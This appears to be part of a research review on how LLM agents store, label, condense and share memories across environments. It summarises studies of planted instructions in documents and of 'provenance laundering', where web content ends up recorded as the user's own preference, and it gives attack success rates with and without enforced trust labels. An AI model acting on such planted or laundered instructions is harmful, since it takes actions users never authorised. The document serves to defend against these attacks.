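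*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared labels that the model only reads with labels that software enforces. Six models each played an office assistant over 60 sessions and read documents, some of which contained planted details or instructions. Without labels, between 2% and 93% of the planted items led to a wrong action, depending on the model. With labels that the model only read, the rate was at most 1% for four models, but 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. With enforced labels, it was zero for five models and about 5% for Llama, and a simulated user had approved all of Llama's remaining errors.

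Even when nobody had planted anything, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user. That share fell from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model, because some genuine information comes from outside and the assistant had to ask the user before acting on it.

When a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it always chose the trusted one. The failures came when it had only untrusted memories. This suggests that a tagged game skill would do little harm if the library also held a suitable skill for the mail program, and that the risk is greatest when the game skill is the only match.

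### How condensing loses the source

A tag can also disappear before anything reads it. For example, a model might condense several notes about pop-ups in the farming game into "Pop-ups are harmless, so press Enter", which no longer mentions the game.

Zhan and colleagues measured how often this kind of loss happens by combining seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products. When the claim didn't come from the user, the models left it out of memory 74.0% of the time, kept it without its limits 17.8% of the time, and kept it with its limits 8.2% of the time. About two-thirds of the claims that reached memory looked more authoritative than they were. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the claims. These were ordinary claims that could be true, so the loss doesn't depend on an attack.

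Instructions can reduce the problem. When Zhan and colleagues made the models store the claim, it lost its limits in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve who said what and how certain it was, the figure fell to 9.9%.

Ordinary software faults can have the same effect. An early version of IBM's system rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of supporting lessons. Jayaram and colleagues now automatically test that merging preserves this count.

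The system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) keeps links from a merged entry to all its sources, so someone can check the summary against the originals. Such checks would be useful even if no tags were lost, because *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeated condensing made memories worse even when the original experience was sound.

### Provenance laundering

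In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when condensing gives outside information a more trusted source. For example, an agent reads a suggestion on a web page, and its summary presents the suggestion as the user's usual way of working. They call this provenance laundering. Their defence has three main rules:

- The software records the source from the channel through which the information arrived, such as a web page or a message from the user. The model can write "the user confirmed this" in a summary, but that doesn't change the tag.
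- If the tag is missing, the software treats the source as unknown, which is the lowest of six levels of trust.
- The riskier an action is, the more trusted its supporting memories must be. An agent can search on the basis of a web page, but it needs the user's recorded confirmation to buy something, send a message or delete a file.

In a small set of tests, with 30 attacks and 12 legitimate tasks, 93.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. With the full system, no attacks succeeded and all the legitimate actions still went ahead. The result was the same in a larger test based on 3,680 web pages.

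Both the tags and the check were necessary. In a test with a smaller model, readable notes about the source did not help on their own, and 96.7% of attacks succeeded. Without reliable tags, the check stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate action.

When 20% of the provenance tags were missing, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When 10% of confirmations were forged, however, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The legitimate actions in these tests already had the user's recorded confirmation, so their high success rates show that the system recognises confirmations but don't show that it leaves everyday work undisturbed.

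The rule about channels would suit an agent that plays games and uses applications. Its software could record the active program with each screenshot, without relying on the model to mention it. The check before an action would be harder to adapt. Xu and colleagues assign risks to tools with distinct purposes, such as searching or sending an email, but an agent like Cradle presses Enter for both. The software would have to work out from the screen what pressing the key would do.

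### Inheritance from several sources

When an agent combines two entries, the software needs a rule for tagging the result. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose one in *ClawMMU*, a design for protecting agent memory that they have not yet implemented. Each entry has an owner, a list of origins, a level of authority and a scope, which is the set of tasks and sessions that may use it. For a lesson that combines entries A and B:

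authority(lesson) = min(authority(A), authority(B))

scope(lesson) = scope(A) ∩ scope(B)

In this invented example, the lesson therefore has the lower of the two authority levels, and the agent can use it only in programs where it could use both originals.

| Entry | Authority | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction: "Don't ask me about small things" | Highest | Farming game and mail program |
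| A tip from a website: "Press Enter to clear the game's pop-ups" | Lowest | Farming game |
| Combined lesson: "Clear pop-ups without asking" | Lowest | Farming game |

Without the rule, the lesson might inherit the user's authority and apply to the mail program as well. Hu and colleagues trace the idea of taking the lowest authority to Kenneth Biba's 1977 work on computer security, which treats anything that reads untrusted data as untrusted.

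The design also covers later corrections. If the owner withdraws the website's tip, the software treats every lesson derived from it, including copies in old backups, as untrusted.

Label inheritance can make a memory less useful if the software applies it too broadly. In Motwani's tests with visible labels but no enforcement, merging a user's own statement with outside information produced an untrusted entry, which later expired. The assistant then asked for details it had already received. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user fell from 100% to 70%. The enforced version never merges trusted entries with untrusted ones. An agent could likewise avoid merging entries from different environments.

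Labelling whole sessions causes the same kind of problem. If a session includes a user's preference, a private email and a web page, a single label has to mark everything as both secret and untrusted. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating system for agents that labels each memory separately, according to the parts of the session that support it. If an agent played the farming game and answered mail in one session, a lesson about attachments would get its label only from the mail. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the session incorrectly could leave a memory with too permissive a label.

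### Trust and fit

An entry can be genuine and still not apply. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic after the booking is cancelled. *MemSecBench* (2026) likewise separates errors about a memory's authority from errors in which an agent uses a correct rule outside its proper range.

The pop-up skill works in the game where the agent learned it, and its tag names that game correctly. The error is using the skill outside that game. A trust label alone couldn't distinguish it from one learned in the mail program, because both come from the agent's own experience. In ClawMMU, both would start with the lowest authority because a model wrote them. If the owner approved both, only their scope would stop the agent from using the pop-up skill in the mail program.

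The tag therefore has to record where the skill works, and the software needs a rule for comparing that with the current environment. Requiring an exact match would exclude the pop-up skill, but it would also exclude a game skill for choosing a file in a standard Windows dialog, which would probably work in the mail program. A looser rule could admit the file skill, but someone would have to decide which environments are similar enough. If the software decided by comparing descriptions, it could repeat the original search's mistake, because the two programs' pop-ups look alike.

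## Does separate memory for each environment prevent carry-over, and what does it cost?

With memory isolation, nobody has to decide which environments are similar enough to share a skill. The agent keeps a separate store for each environment, and by default it never reads one store while acting in another. If R(q, M, k) stands for the k entries in store M that best match a query q, an agent acting in environment e receives:

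shared memory: R(q, M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₙ, k)

isolated memory: R(q, Mₑ, k)

Here Mₑ contains only entries that the agent wrote in e.

When each environment has its own memory, retrieval can't bring the pop-up skill from the farming game into the mail program, however well its description matches the task. The same applies to reflections. Two games can each keep their own `open_map`, and every library stays smaller. Skill shadowing should be less of a problem in smaller libraries, though *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, cautions that the drop measured in the shadowing study doesn't estimate the typical effect of a large library.

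Two surveys treat separation as a general principle. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, trace many failures of agent systems to a loss of separation at a boundary, such as the one between an agent and its tools. They suggest that dividing memory may protect agents more durably than filtering prompts, but they focus mainly on attacks. Ding and colleagues include "scope non-expansion" among the rules that a memory system should keep. Isolation by environment is a strict version of this rule, since it limits each entry to one environment permanently.

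### Routes that isolation leaves open

Separate memory stores limit only what an agent can retrieve, so behaviour can still carry over through material that all environments share, such as general prompts and base skills. The Red Dead Redemption 2 wording in Cradle's CapCut prompt carried over this way. A developer who sees an agent hesitate over pop-ups in a game might also add "close pop-ups promptly" to a general prompt or base skill, and the rule would then apply in the mail program too.

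Summaries can also carry lessons between environments. An agent might play a game in the morning, answer mail in the afternoon and then write one summary of the day. If it reads that summary before it next opens its mail, a lesson from the game can reach it without any search of the game's store. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory system that produces daily summaries as text files, partly for agents to use in planning. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes that software record the inputs to every summary, which would at least make mixed summaries easy to identify. The agent's recent screenshots and running notes cause the same problem if they stay in the prompt when it switches programs.

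Isolation also fails if the software misidentifies the environment. The agent then reads the wrong store and may write new entries into it, which remain after the error is corrected. Even when the environment is identified correctly, a search can return entries from outside the permitted scope. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes another memory system, which turns off keyword search at its strictest isolation level for this reason.

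### Training on stored experience

Developers can also train the backbone model on what an agent has recorded. The lessons then become part of the weights, which the agent uses in every environment.

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describe an agent that learns from its own play in this way. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, and its backbone is a version of Gemini that the team trained mostly on recordings of people playing games. To improve it in a new game, they repeat four steps:

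1. A Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that the agent can probably do.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts.

In ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to it, the agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, its average score was above 50 on all of them. The same model scored the agent in training and in the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model rewards. But the agent also got further in the game when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

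The training also helped in environments where the agent had not practised. The SIMA Team used Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic worlds, to create city scenes for training and natural landscapes for testing. Training in the cities improved the agent's scores on most of the landscape tasks. The agent had no stored entry to retrieve, so separate memory for each environment would not have prevented this carry-over.

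Training on games can also weaken abilities unrelated to games. After the initial training, the agent scored 4.0% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 25.5% lower on a mathematics test and 16.3% lower on a science test. After further training on its own attempts at tasks with checkable results, the losses were 8.4%, 15.4% and 19.5%. The SIMA Team call the losses modest, but they occurred even though the team had mixed ordinary training data with the game data to preserve these abilities.

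More recent game agents learn from larger amounts of generated play. Luo and colleagues describe Game2Player, which uses one agent to turn web games into 568 practice environments and other agents to play them. Training a model on 307 hours of this play raised its progress on the GameWorld benchmark from 30.0% to 53.1%. Another model, Player-1, learned from 6,044 recorded game sessions and then practised in sixteen artificial environments. It completed 38.3% of a set of Minecraft tasks, while the best alternative completed 12.6%.

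These figures measure success in games and don't show whether the training changed how a model treats warnings or confirmations in office software. To keep environments isolated, developers would have to leave stored experience out of training or keep a separately trained model for each environment. Deleting an entry from a store doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

### Program boundaries and norm boundaries

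Giving each program its own memory store works best if the norms change exactly where the program changes. The following invented cases show how one can change without the other.

| Case | Does the program change? | Do the norms change? | Result with one store per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game and a mail service in two browser tabs | No | Yes | A lesson from the game can affect the mail |
| A game's shop, which takes both game coins and real money | No | Yes | "Spend freely" can lead to a real purchase |
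| A database tool with test records and live records | No | Yes | "Delete everything and start again" can destroy live data |
| Two mail programs | Yes | No | Caution learned in one doesn't reach the other |

Separate memory blocks good norms as well as bad ones. After a complaint, an agent might learn in Outlook to check the list of recipients before sending an email. In another mail program, it would start without that lesson and might repeat the mistake.

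Even one game can contain several sets of rules. *OmniGameArena* (2026) tested skills in altered versions of the games where agents had learned them. In SharedFloor, a cooperative game, the skills helped in all 16 tests because the changes only moved items and workbenches. In Last-Stand, where floor tiles drop away, some agents had learned to stand still unless their own tile turned red. This was the best policy when single tiles fell, but it worked badly when a whole cluster fell. When the dangerous tiles followed the player, all four models gained or lost little from the skills.

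Most current designs, including Memanto and ElephantBroker, divide memory by agent or session rather than by game or application. Memanto gives each agent its own store, which the agent can read in all its sessions, so an agent that plays games and answers mail would use one store for both. ElephantBroker limits a personal assistant to memories from the current session by default, but lets a research agent search everything.

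Memory is also commonly separated by project, but a project can be too broad a unit as well. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents misuse what they remember from earlier sessions on the same software, for example by applying a reviewer's preference beyond the one module it concerns. The rates were 16.7% for using memories too broadly and 47.4% for importing irrelevant ones. The tasks are designed to provoke such errors, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

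A designer could instead define environments by the consequences of actions in them, with separate stores for test and live data, or for game coins and real money. This fits the norms better, but each store would hold less experience, and the software would need a reliable way to tell the cases apart.

### When borrowing is worth the risk

Keeping a separate memory for each environment prevents useful transfers, such as the web-research skill that Alzubi and colleagues reused on a second benchmark. Whether the separation is worthwhile depends on how often a skill from one environment fits another and how much harm it does when it doesn't.

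Suppose a borrowed skill gains g when it fits and loses h when it does not, compared with having no borrowed skill. If the misfit rate is p, the average result of borrowing is (1 − p)g − ph. This is positive only when:

p < g / (g + h)

For example, a borrowed skill might save one minute when it fits and cause twenty minutes of repair work when it does not. Borrowing then saves time on average only if fewer than 1 in 21 borrowed skills (about 4.8%) fail to fit.

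| Gain when the skill fits | Loss when it does not | Borrowing pays below this misfit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |

The misfit rate here is how often a borrowed skill goes wrong when used, not the share of skills in the library that would be unsuitable.

The first row of the table is a reason to be careful with benchmark results. A pass/fail benchmark gives a lost task the same weight as a gained one, so sharing can look beneficial even if almost half of the uses that change a result make it worse. The same misfit rate could be unacceptable in software that sends messages or deletes files.

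A check before each action changes the calculation. If it blocks a share c of the misfits and, by mistake, a share b of the good uses, borrowing pays when:

p < (1 − b)g / ((1 − b)g + (1 − c)h)

With g = 1 and h = 20, a check that catches 90% of misfits and blocks no good uses raises the limit from 4.8% to 33%. If the check also blocks 20% of good uses, the limit is still 29%, so when misfits do this much harm, even an overcautious check can help.

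The average loss can also be small even when a rare misfit is disastrous. If 99 misfits in 100 waste no time and the other wastes 2,000 minutes, the average is still 20 minutes. Someone who could not recover from losing 2,000 minutes at once should require a lower misfit rate than the formula gives.

### Experiments with shared and separate stores

No published experiment seems to compare shared and separate memory stores for an agent that both plays games and uses desktop software. The closest comparisons involve websites, simulated households and teams of agents.

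Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested an agent design called ShareMem by having it predict the next action on recorded web pages. They divided human demonstrations among 20 simulated users so that no user's own memory covered the website in their test task. Qwen 3.6-27B got 36.9% of steps right with no memory, 43.1% with the user's own experience of other websites, and 47.2% when it could also use other users' experience, which was usually from the website in the task.

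Completely separating memory by website would therefore have lost about 6 points here, because the agent would have had nothing to retrieve. Some of those points may come from examples that show what a correct answer looks like, rather than from knowledge about websites.

Borrowing other users' experience helped less as users gained relevant experience of their own. It raised the score by 4.1 points when the user's own store covered the right website for none of the tasks and by 1.3 points when the store covered about half, but lowered the score by 0.1 points when the store covered nearly all. An agent could therefore keep much of the benefit by borrowing only when its own store has no good match.

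The advantage of sharing also depended on where the experience came from. It fell from 4.7 points to 0.3 when Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, including failures. Most agents that build their own memories are closer to this second condition.

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared separate, shared and combined memory in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Four agents gathered experience in different parts of the benchmark. Each kept its own records and added general procedures to a shared store. In unfamiliar room layouts, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 89.6% of tasks with only an agent's own records, 97.1% with only the shared store and 97.9% with both.

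The combined system chose records that fitted the current state, goal and stage of the task. When it skipped this selection and put five records from each store in the prompt, success in unfamiliar layouts fell by 16 points, to about 82%. That is lower than with isolated memory, though some of the loss may come from choosing the agent's own records less carefully. All the environments were households with similar actions, so the common store was much more useful than records from a farming game would be for an agent using a mail program.

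*CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the side effects of sharing memory. Teams of agents divided up a job, and each agent always received the results it needed from the others. The researchers varied whether agents could also see the rest of the team's records. They then took tasks that an agent had completed, added one unsuitable record, such as an outdated result, and measured how often the agent still succeeded.

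| Measure | No extra sharing | All records in the prompt | Search of a shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding jobs completed | 0% | 16% | 18% |
| Success despite an unsuitable record, coding | 89.4% | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| Success despite an unsuitable record, using apps and tools | 97.1% | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Success despite an unsuitable record, finding documents | 60.9% | 80.6% | 75.0% |
| Tokens used | 489,000 | 672,000 | 621,000 |

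Sharing records helped the teams finish coding jobs but made agents easier to mislead in coding and in using apps. It made them harder to mislead when they searched for documents, perhaps because the extra records helped them recognise the unsuitable one. Zhao and colleagues studied agents working on the same job, where other agents' records are often relevant. Sharing between unrelated programs would probably help less, but the risk of being misled would remain.

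### Designs between isolation and a shared store

A designer could share low-level skills across environments, such as clicking a named button, and keep longer plans separate. This design has some support from the finding that training on games improves general control of an interface more widely than knowledge of a particular world. But a low-level skill can still contain a norm, as the pop-up skill does. It would be safer to share only skills that leave the choice to the model, such as clicking whichever button it names.

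ShareMem makes a similar distinction between users. It shares procedures and reminders of which preferences to look up, but takes the preferences themselves from the current user's store. On a coding benchmark, this scored 1.3 to 7.6 points higher than a version that also shared preferences, depending on the model.

The shared preferences had labels naming their owners, and the prompt told agents not to let them override the current user's. Hu and colleagues still found that agents had wrongly applied another user's preference in 3% to 4% of the failed tasks where they had seen one. This rate isn't comparable with the 4.8% limit, because the audit left out successful tasks.

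The same design could work for environments. A shared skill might be "read the options, look up this program's rule on confirmations, then click", with each program's rule kept in its own store. The agent could then reuse the skill in the mail program without carrying over the assumption from the game that pop-ups are harmless.

Another option is to keep new skills separate and promote them to a common store once there is enough evidence. In MemCo, a procedure for filling a kettle and heating it can be promoted, while the kettle's location stays local. The system estimates a cautious lower bound on the procedure's success rate and promotes it if the bound is at least 0.35. For s successes with no failures, the bound is:

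s / (s + 2.7)

One success gives 0.27, which is too low, but two give 0.43, which is enough. The rule adds up episodes from all the agents and doesn't seem to require that they come from different environments. The pop-up skill's 14 successes in the farming game would give 0.84, so the system could promote the skill without testing it in any other environment.

Requiring a test in a second environment would be a better safeguard, but one success there would prove little. To be 95% confident that the misfit rate is below 4.8%, an agent would need about 62 independent successes in a row, since (20/21)⁶² ≈ 0.05. That result would apply only to situations like those tested, not to a third program. The tests should also run in a copy with harmless data, because trying the pop-up skill on real mail could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

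Promotion should be reversible too. Liao and colleagues remove a procedure from the common store if later evidence brings its bound below the limit. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that lets developers extend a memory from one session to a whole project, or use a memory from another project in the current session only. In its user study, the tool's advantage in scoping memories correctly was clear in the second session of each project, which suggests that people often need to see a memory in use before they can judge where it applies.

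With read-only borrowing, an agent can consult a skill from another store but can't change it. *Memorix* (2026) describes a system that gives a project a fixed selection from a larger memory and records which selection each run received. If an agent borrowed a game skill this way while working in Outlook, an apparent success in Outlook would not count towards the skill's record in the game. The agent could still click the wrong thing, and it could save a copy of the skill in the Outlook store unless the software prevented that.

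Limiting borrowed skills to actions the agent can undo would address the wrong click more directly, because a misfit would do less harm. If the loss from a misfit fell from 20 to 1, borrowing would help on average at any misfit rate below 50%. The agent could then borrow a skill for sorting messages into folders, but to delete messages permanently it would need either a skill learned in the mail program itself or the user's approval.
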